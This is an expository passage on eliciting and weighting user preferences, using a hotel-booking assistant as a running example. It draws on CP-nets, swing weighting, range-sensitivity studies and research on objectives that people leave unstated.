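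On this definition, you can't infer anything from a stated goal about the attributes the user left out. Wellman and Doyle allow the user to have any preferences over those attributes, so goals rank two outcomes only if the outcomes match in everything the goals don't cover and one achieves every goal the other does. If the user asks only for free cancellation, the request doesn't settle whether Birch is better than Alder, because the two hotels also differ in price and bars. An assistant that picks Birch has made assumptions about those attributes. It may have assumed that the user doesn't care about them, but the request doesn't support that.

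### A network for the hotel

Boutilier and colleagues designed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, to record how preferences over one attribute depend on other attributes. An arrow from one attribute to another means that preferences over the second depend on the level of the first. Each attribute has a table that ranks its levels for every combination of levels of the attributes that point to it. Each ranking applies when all other attributes are held equal.

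Suppose a guest would rather take the train than hire a car, but may have to drive if there is a strike. They like low prices and want parking only when they drive. Their network has three attributes and one arrow:

**Travel → Parking**  **Price**

| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | None | Train over car |
| Parking | Car | Parking over no parking |
| Parking | Train | Equally good |
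| Price | None | $150 over $200 |

If the guest takes the train, they are indifferent to parking, so the network ranks the $150 hotel without parking above the $200 hotel with it. The $150 hotel is as good as an imaginary $150 hotel with parking, which is better than the $200 hotel because the two differ only in price. If the guest drives, a $150 hotel with parking comes first and a $200 hotel without parking comes last. But the network doesn't rank the two hotels that the assistant actually found, because one is cheaper and the other has parking. The assistant therefore can't choose between them, even though it knows that the guest prefers a lower price and prefers to have parking.

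The network also implies rankings that the guest may not have noticed. The guest prefers the train, other things equal, and doesn't care about parking when taking it, so they must prefer the train and no parking to a car and parking at the same price. In general, as Boutilier and colleagues note, violating a preference is worse than violating one that depends on it. Their example is a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish and red with vegetables. These preferences imply that the diner would rather have fish soup with the wrong wine than vegetable soup with the right one.

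If an attribute in such a network is marked "equally good" but has an arrow to another attribute whose ranking it reverses, no consistent set of preferences fits, for the reason given in the three-step proof. If a guest wants a car only if there is parking, and parking only if they have a car, the network needs arrows in both directions between travel and parking. *CP-nets* suggests either allowing such a loop or merging the two attributes into one. If they are merged, the guest ranks the four combinations of travel and parking.

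*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2006) extended CP-nets with statements about which attribute is more important, including conditional ones. In its flight example, a traveler prefers economy class at night, because they don't care where they sleep and the seats are much cheaper. They prefer business class by day, when they are awake to enjoy it. The traveler also considers a stopover more important than business class on a daytime KLM flight, but less important on a daytime British Airways flight.

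If the hotel guest adds "when I drive, parking is more important than price", the network ranks the $200 hotel with parking first. But the statement also means that any improvement in parking outweighs any increase in price, so the guest would have to accept a room at $2,000 too. Brafman and colleagues acknowledge this problem for attributes with more than two levels and suggest merging the attributes to express finer trade-offs. For price, it is simpler to ask the guest how many dollars parking is worth when they drive.

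### Whether better attributes restore independence

Brafman and colleagues call preferential independence a strong property and therefore "not very common". Bouyssou and Pirlot report that analysts almost universally assume at least the weak form, but say exceptions are easy to think of. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white with fish. Someone who prefers pizza to steak may still want steak tomorrow if they are having pizza today. Morton describes a house buyer who would use extra space for parties if the house were cheap. If it were expensive, they would have no money left to entertain, and the space would only mean more cleaning.

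Many analysts reply that such failures almost always come from a poor choice of attributes. The person choosing meals wants variety, so variety should be an attribute. Keeney (1981) turned this idea into a procedure in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*. The analyst finds out why one preference depends on another, then divides or transforms the attributes so that they depend on each other less. Wellman and Doyle make a similar suggestion for someone who wants to wear a raincoat only when out in the rain. The goal "I am dry" expresses what the person wants and doesn't reverse when the rain stops.

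For the hotel, the assistant can replace "parking" with "ease of arrival", measured in minutes from the train or parked car to the hotel. Suppose both hotels are 10 minutes from the station, but the $200 hotel's car park is 2 minutes from its door and the nearest garage to the $150 hotel is 27 minutes away. If the guest drives and values each minute at $3, the 25 minutes saved are worth $75.

| Guest arrives by | $150 hotel: price plus time | $200 hotel: price plus time | Better hotel |
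|---|---|---|---|
| Train | $150 + $30 = $180 | $200 + $30 = $230 | $150 |
| Car | $150 + $81 = $231 | $200 + $6 = $206 | $200 |

One additive formula, with the same value per minute, now gives the right answer for both trips because the guest always prefers a shorter walk, however they travel. The assistant still needs to know how the guest is arriving, but the guest can state that fact more reliably than a preference about parking. If the plan changes from train to car, the assistant can recalculate the minutes without asking about preferences again.

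The repair works only if the new attribute captures the reason for the old preference. A guest with an electric car may want parking to charge it overnight, and a short walk from a garage without a charger wouldn't help. Changing the attributes can also hide a dependence instead of removing it. Wellman and Doyle show that "I am wearing a raincoat" becomes a goal if the list of attributes includes "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". In dry weather, putting on the coat then always changes other attributes too, so only comparisons made in the rain hold other things equal. The person still dislikes wearing the coat in the sun, but that dislike no longer affects whether wearing it counts as a goal.

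Redefinition can always remove the dependence by merging every attribute into one called "the whole trip", but the user would then have to rank every possible trip. The analysts' reply is convincing when someone can identify the purpose behind a preference and measure how well each option serves it, as with minutes of walking. An analyst can spend an afternoon finding that purpose, whereas a booking assistant may have only one sentence to go on. The assistant should be most suspicious of "I don't care" when it refers to something people usually want for a particular activity, such as a desk, a kitchen or a cot. A traveler who said on holiday that they didn't care about a desk may need one on their next business trip.

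## Asking whether and how much an attribute matters

An assistant that doubts an "I don't care" can ask something more precise. Suppose a guest wants a hotel in Vienna, where rooms cost from €100 to €200 a night and noise at night ranges from 30 to 70 decibels. The request doesn't mention noise. To find out what the omission means, the assistant needs answers to four questions, in this order:

1. Does any change in noise make a room better or worse for this guest?
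2. If so, does the guest want less noise, more noise or some level in between?
3. How widely does noise vary among the rooms on offer?
4. How much is it worth to the guest to go from the worst level in that range to the best?

If no change in the attribute matters to the guest, the assistant can stop after the first answer. Otherwise it has to know which direction the guest prefers before it can call either end of the range "worst", and it has to know the range before it can ask what the full improvement is worth. These questions don't help with an attribute that neither the guest nor the assistant thought to list.

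On its own, the answer to "How important is nightlife, from 1 to 5?" doesn't show whether a hotel guest wants nightlife nearby, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. A guest who wants a street full of bars and a guest who wants none can both answer 5. A 1 may come from someone who doesn't care, or from someone who does care but assumes every hotel in their price range is on a quiet street.

The assistant also has to ask about levels in the middle of the range. A guest who likes six bars best may find none and fifteen equally bad, and will look indifferent if the assistant compares only those two extremes.

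### Feelings with a feature and without it

In 1984 the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues published a questionnaire that finds out whether a feature matters, and in which direction, with a pair of questions. How would you feel if the product had this feature? How would you feel if it didn't? Each time, the person picks one of five answers, which run from "I like it" to "I dislike it". A table then turns the pair of answers into a category:

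| With the feature | Without it: like | Without it: expect | Without it: neutral | Without it: can live with | Without it: dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | Questionable | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive | One-dimensional |
| Expect | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| Neutral | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| Can live with | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
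| Dislike | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Questionable |

Guests enjoy an attractive feature, such as a free drink on arrival, but don't miss it when it isn't there. A one-dimensional feature pleases them when it is there and annoys them when it isn't. They notice a must-be feature, such as the lock on the door, only when it is missing. They would rather not have a reverse feature.

The questionnaire distinguishes between the two users who left the nightlife slider at 0. The indifferent user is neutral about having bars nearby and about having none. The light sleeper dislikes having bars nearby and likes having none, so nightlife counts as "reverse" for that user.

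"Indifferent" is broader in this table than in the definition given earlier. It includes someone who expects a fitness room but can live without one, although those two answers suggest a mild preference. The questionnaire also treats a feature as either present or absent. The guest who wants six bars would dislike both a street with fifteen and a street with none. The table classifies that pair of answers as "questionable", as if the guest had misread something, but the answers are coherent. The questionnaire also doesn't measure amounts, so the assistant learns that the light sleeper wants fewer bars but not how much they would pay to avoid them.

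### Swing weighting

Morton describes swing weighting as the most popular way to obtain weights for an additive value function. A swing is a move from the worst level of an attribute to the best. Morton asks a house buyer to imagine owning a house that is worst in every respect, and a fairy godmother who grants improvements one at a time. For the guest in Vienna, with a fitness room as a third attribute, the steps are:

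1. The assistant describes a room with the worst level of everything, which costs €200, has 70 decibels of noise and comes without a fitness room.
2. It asks which attribute the guest would move to its best level first. The guest chooses the price, from €200 to €100.
3. It asks what the guest would improve next. The guest chooses noise, from 70 to 30 decibels, and says that the fitness room would make no difference.
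4. It gives the price swing 100 points and asks how much the noise swing is worth by comparison. The guest says two fifths as much, so noise gets 40 points and the fitness room gets 0.
5. It divides by the total of 140, which gives weights of 0.71 for price, 0.29 for noise and 0 for the fitness room.

This zero is better evidence of indifference than a zero on a slider, because the guest has considered both levels and turned down the improvement. But it can mislead if the assistant is wrong about which level the guest would find best. If the assistant assumes that more nightlife is better and offers the light sleeper a change from no bars to fifteen, she or he will decline, and the assistant will record a strong dislike as a weight of zero. The guest who likes six bars will also decline. Asking beforehand about direction and middle levels prevents both mistakes.

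A guest's zero may also apply only to the situation they have in mind. For example, a guest who is coming by train may give parking a zero. Asking about the same swing again with a different means of travel would show this.

### Trade-off questions

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to compensate for doing less well on another. The assistant can ask the guest for one directly. It can describe a noisy room at €100 and 70 decibels and a quiet one at €200 and 30 decibels, then raise the price of the noisy room until the guest finds the two equally good.

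| Price of the noisy room when the two tie | What the guest would pay for the quieter room |
|---|---|
| €160 | €40, or €1 per decibel |
| €200 | Nothing |
| €215 | Less than nothing, since they would pay €15 for the noise |

One answer shows whether noise matters over this range, which end is better and how much the difference is worth. An indifferent guest will call the rooms equal when their prices are equal. The answer can also reveal a preference for the noisier room, provided the assistant keeps raising the price past €200. A guest who is torn between the rooms may also call them equal, so the assistant still needs the small-bonus test.

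The assistant has to know how the guest values money across the price range to turn the answer into a weight. Morton's buyer would accept a price of £180,000 instead of £120,000 to get a larger house. That £60,000 increase is 60% of the price range but only half of the range's value to the buyer, who minds an increase more when the house is already expensive. Size therefore gets half the weight of price.

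Trade-off answers also vary with features of the question that shouldn't matter. In *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000), 53 people answered questions about buying a CD player or a television from shops at different distances. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16 when they were asked what they would pay to buy a $90 CD player an hour closer to home, but about $40 when they were asked how far they would travel to get a $110 player for $90. Both figures nearly doubled, to $29 and $76, for a television at three times the price.

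An hour's drive takes the same time whatever someone is buying, but Baron suggests that people judge the money it saves them as a proportion of the price. A hotel guest who does this would pay more for quiet when rooms cost €600 than when they cost €100, so the amount they give for one trip may be wrong for the next.

### Weights from a ranking

Many people would rather rank attributes than assign numbers to them. In *SMARTS and SMARTER*, Edwards and Barron (1994) improved SMART, an older technique in which people rated importance without regard to range. In SMARTS, people weight the swing in each attribute from its worst level to its best. In SMARTER, they only rank the swings, and the weights are calculated from that ranking.

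The calculation takes the average of all the weights that fit the order. With three attributes, the weights must add up to 1, and no weight may be larger than the one ranked above it. The extreme cases are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Their average is about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). In general, the attribute in place k out of n receives

wₖ = (1/n)(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

The last-ranked attribute gets a weight of 1/n², which is never zero. A guest who ranks the fitness room third of three because the form requires a complete ranking therefore gives it a weight of 0.11 despite not caring about it. If the assistant first asks whether the fitness room matters and removes it when the guest says no, the formula gives 0.75 for price and 0.25 for noise, close to the 0.71 and 0.29 from the swings. A ranking is a reasonable shortcut for weighting attributes that matter, but it can't show that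 an attribute doesn't matter.

### How a narrow range shrinks a weight

Suppose the guest would pay €1 to avoid each decibel, at any level of noise. The assistant narrows the search to quiet hotels, where noise is between 30 and 35 decibels but prices still span a €100 range. It then asks for swing weights again.

| Rooms considered | Value of the full noise swing | Value of the full price swing | Weight of noise |
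|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70 decibels | €40 | €100 | 40/140, about 0.29 |
| 30 to 35 decibels | €5 | €100 | 5/105, about 0.05 |

The weight on noise has fallen to a sixth of what it was, though the guest cares about noise as much as before. Each weight is correct for its own list. The assistant will go wrong if it saves the 0.05 as "this guest hardly cares about noise" and reuses it the next time it searches the whole city. The noise swing would then cover 40 decibels, but the saved weight would still make it worth only a twentieth of the price swing, or €5. Each decibel would count for €0.125, an eighth of what the guest would pay.

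An assistant that underestimates how much a guest cares about noise can book the wrong room. For example, one room costs €130 and has a noise level of 65 decibels, while another costs €150 and has a level of 30. The guest would pay up to €35 more for the quieter room, which costs only €20 more. But the assistant values the difference in noise at less than €5, so it books the noisier room.

The assistant makes the opposite mistake when it applies the whole-city weight of 0.29 to the shortlist. It then values a 5-decibel difference at €40, or €8 per decibel, and may spend far too much on a difference the guest can barely hear.

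A near-zero weight on an attribute can mean that the guest doesn't care about it, or that the rooms hardly differ on it. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) discusses an argument that safety becomes unimportant in choosing a bridge design once every design far exceeds the standard. Monat answers that safety remains vital to the person deciding, and only the small differences in safety are unimportant. Someone who later considers a flimsy bridge shouldn't reuse the weight set for the safe designs.

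In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) place each attribute in a grid, with columns for how important it is to the decision and rows for how widely it varies. An important attribute that varies little and an unimportant one that varies a lot go into different cells, even if they end up with the same weight. The US Army used this method to rank about 100 installations for its 2005 round of base closures.

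It is simpler for a booking assistant to save "€1 per decibel, asked about 30 to 70 decibels" than a weight. The assistant can calculate a new weight from this rate whenever the list changes. It should keep the range because a decibel may be worth more to the guest at 65 than at 35.

### Whether people adjust their weights

So far the guest has answered every question as the theory requires, but real people often give an attribute nearly the same weight whatever its range. Baron quotes Keeney, who in a 1992 book called this "the most common critical mistake".

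*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments comparing three ways of asking how much an attribute matters. As Baron describes the design, participants weighed a job's starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against vacation, which ranged from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range should roughly double its weight relative to salary. The relative weight didn't increase when participants rated importance directly. It increased with swing and trade-off questions, but by less than it should have. The trade-off questions also put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods.

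Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, likewise varied the attribute ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. The shortfall was larger when people stated ratios between weights than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression.

Von Nitzsch and Weber measured the adjustment with a range sensitivity index. With each weight w expressed as the ratio w/(1 − w), the index is the change people make in this ratio divided by the change the new range requires. It is 0 for someone who ignores the range and 1 for someone who adjusts fully. According to Monat, the index in von Nitzsch and Weber's study ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

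In the decibel example, the ratio for noise should fall from 0.40 to 0.05 when the list narrows from 70 to 35 decibels. With an index of 0.34, it falls only to 0.28, which values a decibel at €5.62 instead of €1. The next table repeats the calculation with the indices that Monat reports for Fischer's three methods.

| How the assistant asks | Index | Implied value of a decibel on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
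| Rate the importance | 0.12 | €7.16 |
| Compare the swings | 0.62 | €3.66 |
| Trade one attribute for another | 0.63 to 0.78 | €3.59 to €2.54 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | €1.00 |

These are illustrations, because Fischer's vacation ranges differed by a factor of two while the noise ranges differ by a factor of eight. But the order of the methods is a good reason to prefer swings and trade-offs to importance ratings.

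The direction of the error depends on which list the guest saw first. If the assistant asks about the quiet shortlist and then about the whole city, the ratio should rise from 0.05 to 0.40. With an index of 0.34, it rises only to 0.17, or €0.42 per decibel. A guest who had good reason to give noise almost no weight on the shortlist may therefore still give it too little when considering the whole city.

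One explanation is that people have their own idea of an attribute's plausible range and keep to it, whatever range they are given. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) reached this conclusion after students weighed the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and the weights barely changed with the attributes' ranges. On this view, a guest who rates noise as fairly important is thinking of hotels in general, which is sensible but doesn't tell the assistant how to choose within the shortlist.

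The evidence is mixed. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* compared five measures and found that the range affected all of them, including self-reported ratings. Monat claims that every study shows people violating the principle, but the classification of at least one result is questionable. Monat lists experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron in which weights didn't respond to range in five cases out of six. Baron says that participants rated whole options, and that the amount of one attribute they would give up for another stayed the same when the range changed. Under the theory, this amount should stay the same, as it does for a guest who pays €1 per decibel on every list.

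Those experiments suggested that rating whole options was a good way to measure trade-offs, but Baron became more pessimistic after finding that such ratings also depend on the size of the prices involved.

Questions about money have a similar problem. Baron cites a study of car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. An assistant that divided each answer by the size of the risk reduction would get a value per unit two and a half times as high from the smaller reduction.

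Baron reports two remedies. One is to fix neither amount in advance and ask the person for two changes that matter equally, such as a rise in price and a drop in noise. The other is to show people where their answers are inconsistent and let them resolve the conflict. An assistant could ask a guest how much it is worth to reduce noise from 70 decibels to 50, from 50 to 30, and from 70 to 30. If the guest says €30, €30 and €35, the assistant can point out that the first two add up to €60, not €35, and ask which answer to change. In a study of health preferences that used such checks, participants raised no serious objections.

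### Fixing the scale instead

Monat goes further, arguing that if people won't adjust their weights to the options in front of them, analysts should stop asking them to and change the scale instead. The usual scale is local, running from 0 for the worst available option to 100 for the best. A global scale takes its end points from the person's wider experience, such as the prices they would call terrible and excellent for a car of that type. The person then rates the importance of each attribute once, and the weights stay the same for every list.

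In Monat's example, a buyer compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and the most expensive car is clearly the best in every other respect. On a local scale, the $200 difference covers the whole range, so the cheapest car wins. It still wins narrowly if the buyer adjusts the weights with an index of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weighting. On a global scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score almost the same, so the most expensive car wins.

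Monat then tried both approaches on 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using similar cars priced at about $23,000. With global scales and importance ratings, everyone's answers put the best car first and the middle car second. With local scales and swing weights, 41 of the 42 still put the best car first, but six ranked the cheapest car above the middle one, which Monat counts as an error. People whose rankings differed between the two approaches had typically given the $200 price swing a weight of about 0.33, three times the weight others gave it. Two thirds of the participants preferred rating importance to comparing swings.

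The six may not have been wrong. The middle car cost $100 more and offered one extra mile per gallon and one extra point for style. Someone who doesn't care about style could reasonably keep the $100. Monat decided in advance which ranking was ideal, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the two approaches can disagree than it is of which one matches what people want. It also changed the scale and the weighting question together, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

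Decision analysts usually reply that an importance rating means nothing without a range for the attribute. Parnell and Trainor quote Edwards and Barron, who called the original SMART "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored the range. But Parnell and Trainor concede part of Monat's point about psychology, because their students at West Point say they understand swing weights and then go back to rating importance for attributes they think they know well.

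Range matters with global scales too. Monat's participants named anything from $22,000 to $60,000 as a terrible price, and from $10,000 to $22,000 as an excellent one. If one buyer's scale runs from $10,000 to $60,000 and another's from $18,000 to $31,000, and both give price a weight of 0.3, a dollar counts almost four times as much for the second. That difference is right only if each buyer had their own end points in mind when rating importance. Monat suspects that people do, but says this still needs testing.

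Martin and Mazzotta (2018), in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, found that the choice of scale can change which option ranks first. They ranked four hypothetical land-use options on four equally weighted criteria. One option came first with global scales and another with local scales, because a criterion with widely spread scores has more influence on a global scale. They therefore dispute 2009 British guidance that the two scales should give the same ranking.

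The disagreement disappears if the weights change with the scale. On the wide scale, a room with x decibels of noise gets w(70 − x)/40 points for quiet. On the shortlist's own scale, it gets w′(35 − x)/5. If w′ is one eighth of w, each decibel counts the same in both formulas, and if price is treated the same way, the rooms keep their order. The order could change in Martin and Mazzotta's case because they kept the weights equal when they changed the scale. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2009) states that the ranking depends on the scoring scales when the weights stay constant.

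Global scales have a practical advantage for an assistant, as Martin and Mazzotta also point out, because new options can be added without moving the end points. But if an assistant lets guests rate importance because they find it easier, it should first tell them what the scale covers, for instance that 0 means 70 decibels and 10 means 30. It can then check the ratings with a concrete offer. If they imply that quiet is worth €40, the guest should be willing to pay €30 more for the 30-decibel room, but not €50.

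## Preferences people hold but do not mention

An assistant can ask what quiet is worth only after someone has put noise on the list. For everything else, it has nothing to go on but the user's silence. Suppose the guest in Vienna writes "a room near the station for under €150". It is tempting to reason that a guest who cared about noise would have said so. That reasoning assumes four things about a guest who cares:

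- They know that rooms differ in noise.
- They thought of noise while writing the request.
- They had a view about it by then.
- They considered the view worth stating.

If any of these is false, a guest who cares will be as silent as one who doesn't.

Let q be the probability that the guest is indifferent to noise, as the assistant would judge it before reading the request. Let m be the probability that a guest who cares, or would care on reflection, mentions it. If indifferent guests never bring it up, Bayes' rule gives

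P(indifferent | silent) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − m))

The probability m is the product of the probabilities of the four assumptions, each given that the ones before it hold. If each is 0.9, m is about 0.66. With q at 0.5, silence then raises the probability of indifference only to 0.74. The assistant would be wrong about a quarter of the time if it took silence as indifference, even though each assumption looked fairly safe.

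### Attributes the user has no concept of

Some hotels put a hold on a guest's card at check-in, which can tie up money for days. A guest who has never heard of such holds won't think to ask about them. Logicians and economists call this unawareness. It differs from uncertainty, in which the guest knows that such holds exist and can ask whether the hotel uses them.

*Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) presents a logic of knowledge in which people know a statement only if it is true in every situation they consider possible and they are aware of every term in it. Someone who has never heard of quantum computers therefore doesn't even know that these machines either are or aren't faster than ordinary ones, and can't work out what owning one would be worth to them. Similarly, the bookings of a hotel guest who has never heard of card holds won't depend on them, so the guest will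 look indifferent without ever having compared a hotel that uses them with one that doesn't.

Partial awareness lies between the two extremes. Halpern and Piermont define a quantum computer, Q, as a computer, C, with an extra property. A buyer who has read a magazine article may know that there is such a property without knowing what it is:

∃P ∀x (Q(x) ⇔ C(x) ∧ P(x))

This buyer can put a value on a quantum computer. But if there are two kinds and only one suits her, she can't write a contract that asks for the right one, because she has no words for the difference. If she knows that a certain company makes only the wrong kind, the contract can instead let her return any machine of the type that company makes.

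A hotel guest who had trouble with a card last year and never understood why can still say "not on the terms I had at the Alder". An assistant should read that as a request about every term of the Alder booking, including the ones the guest couldn't name.

### What people leave off their own lists

People also leave out things they know. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives and checked the relevant ones. Finally, they matched their own entries to the items they had checked, and any checked item without a match counted as an omission.

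Two groups imagined choosing a business school, which they had recently done in real life. The third group was choosing a summer internship at the time. These students had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people.

| | MBA students, school | Executive MBA students, school | MBA students, internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
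| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Average number checked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Omitted | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share of relevant items omitted | 56% | 54% | 53% |

The students had left out objectives that they considered important. In the first group, 10% had left out the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had left out at least one of their top five. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In that group, 35% had left out their most important objective, and 79% had left out at least one of their top five. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to the ones they had omitted.

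Laziness doesn't explain the omissions well. If students had stopped writing early, those with the shortest lists should have omitted the most, but Bond and colleagues found no such pattern. The true share of omissions may even be higher, because students matched their entries generously. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts.

The figures also show roughly how strongly an omission suggests indifference. Students in the first group left 22 of the 28 items off their own lists, and 7.6 of those 22 (35%) mattered to them. In the other groups the shares were 32% and 36%. About half the items on each master list were irrelevant to the average student, so an omission raised the chance that an item was irrelevant from about a half to about two thirds. The researchers had chosen items that were likely to matter, so the numbers would differ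 for a random attribute of a hotel.

Experienced people with more help did no better. In the 1990s, Keeney interviewed 12 executives about what the new company Seagate Software should achieve. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and other groups. The executives could later revise their lists. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive mentioned 14, and only one mentioned more than half. The executives agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, although a group's approval of a list is weaker evidence than each person checking every item.

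### Prompts that lengthen the list

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed so many objectives. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The earlier data supported both explanations. The researchers sorted each master list into four categories and found that students had covered one fairly well and nearly ignored another.

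The researchers then tried different prompts on 295 MBA students who had already listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. One group only reviewed its list and added anything it had missed. The others first read that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives, and that the missing ones matter just as much.

| Prompt | Average number added | Share who added any |
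|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any others under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

An assistant that ends with "Anything else?" uses the weakest of these prompts. Four out of five people will add nothing, and their silence is weak evidence of what matters to them. The warning made most of the difference. Across the experiment, students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9), so they weren't padding their lists.

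Giving people examples can lead them to leave out more of their own objectives. In another experiment, some students started with four sample objectives for choosing a business school, including its reputation and its ranking. They later recognized an average of 10.8 objectives on the master list that they had left out, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. The samples may have kept their attention on similar objectives. A booking assistant that asks "Anything else, such as breakfast or wifi?" could likewise steer a guest away from thinking about noise.

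### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

A guest may know that rooms differ in noise, read that one measures 46 decibels, and still have no view because they can't tell whether 46 is loud. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, calls such an attribute hard to evaluate independently. It affects people's judgments little when they see one option alone and more when they can compare two.

Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Everyone learned that less distortion means better sound, but only some learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

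| What students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players and the usual range | $222 | $186 |
| One player and the usual range | $222 | $177 |

Anyone who saw only the second row would think buyers wanted capacity and hardly cared about sound. One sentence about the range reversed the order.

Another experiment shows the effect with a single attribute. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10, and told them that her exam was a good measure of academic potential. Students who knew nothing about the distribution of scores gave her an average of 5.1 if her score was 1,100 and 5.8 if it was 1,400, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave her 3.0 and 8.3. Both groups had reason to care about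 the score, but the first group couldn't tell whether it was high or low.

In related work from 1998, Hsee found that people judging options one at a time sometimes put a higher value on the option that offers less. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that this effect appeared again in all three experiments that researchers repeated, with 403 participants.

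If an assistant shows a guest one room at a time and lists a room's noise level as 46 decibels, the guest's silence about the noise is weak evidence of indifference. The assistant would do better to add that rooms in the city range from 30 to 70 decibels, or to show a quieter room for comparison.

### Views that don't seem worth stating

Even a user with a clear preference may not bother to state it. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) assumes that people add a preference only when they expect it to improve the results. If every laptop on the screen weighs about 3 kilograms, a shopper who would love a lighter one has no reason to mention weight.

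Their remedy builds on example-critiquing, in which a search tool shows a few options and the user reacts to them with comments such as "too far from the university". The tool adds each comment to its model of the user's preferences and searches again. Viappiani and colleagues added suggestions, options chosen to draw out preferences that the user hasn't stated. They illustrate the choice with student housing:

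| Option | Rent in francs | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

A student has asked only for a low rent, so the tool shows option 1. She has not mentioned that she would also like an unfurnished place less than 10 minutes away, and option 4 would suit her best. Option 5 differs most from what she has seen, but it is a poor suggestion because option 3 is also an unfurnished apartment and costs less. Option 6 is closest to the university, but it is expensive and furnished.

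A good suggestion loses to other options on the preferences stated so far but would become a serious candidate if the user added one more. It must be better on the new attribute than every option that now beats it, and no worse than any option it now ties with. Option 4 meets this condition if the added preference is "unfurnished". Options 1 and 2 beat it on rent but are furnished, and option 3 has the same rent and is also unfurnished.

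The researchers tested the tool with 40 students. Each student searched for housing with and without suggestions, then went through all the listings to find their true favorite. Accuracy is the share of students who had already picked that favorite with the tool.

| Order of the two searches | Accuracy of first search | Accuracy of second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
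| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The rise from 45% to 80% could partly reflect practice, but accuracy didn't rise on the second search in the other group. First searches are the cleanest comparison because nobody had practiced yet. On those, accuracy was 45% in one group and 72% in the other, with only about 20 students in each.

Students stated an average of 5.8 preferences with suggestions and 4.8 without. Among students who missed their favorite on the first search, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second, compared with 45% of the rest. A further analysis did not confirm that the extra preferences accounted for the whole gain in accuracy. Viappiani and colleagues think suggestions also led students to state better preferences. Some suggestions may also have shown students their favorite directly.

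### Whether asking creates the preference

One objection to all this evidence is that people often construct their preferences while they answer, so a question may create the preference it seems to reveal. Viappiani and colleagues give an example. Suppose the tool asks the student whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't care which, but she wants an unfurnished place, and apartments are usually unfurnished, so she says "apartment". The tool then ranks option 3 above option 4, and she ends up farther from the university because of a preference she never had.

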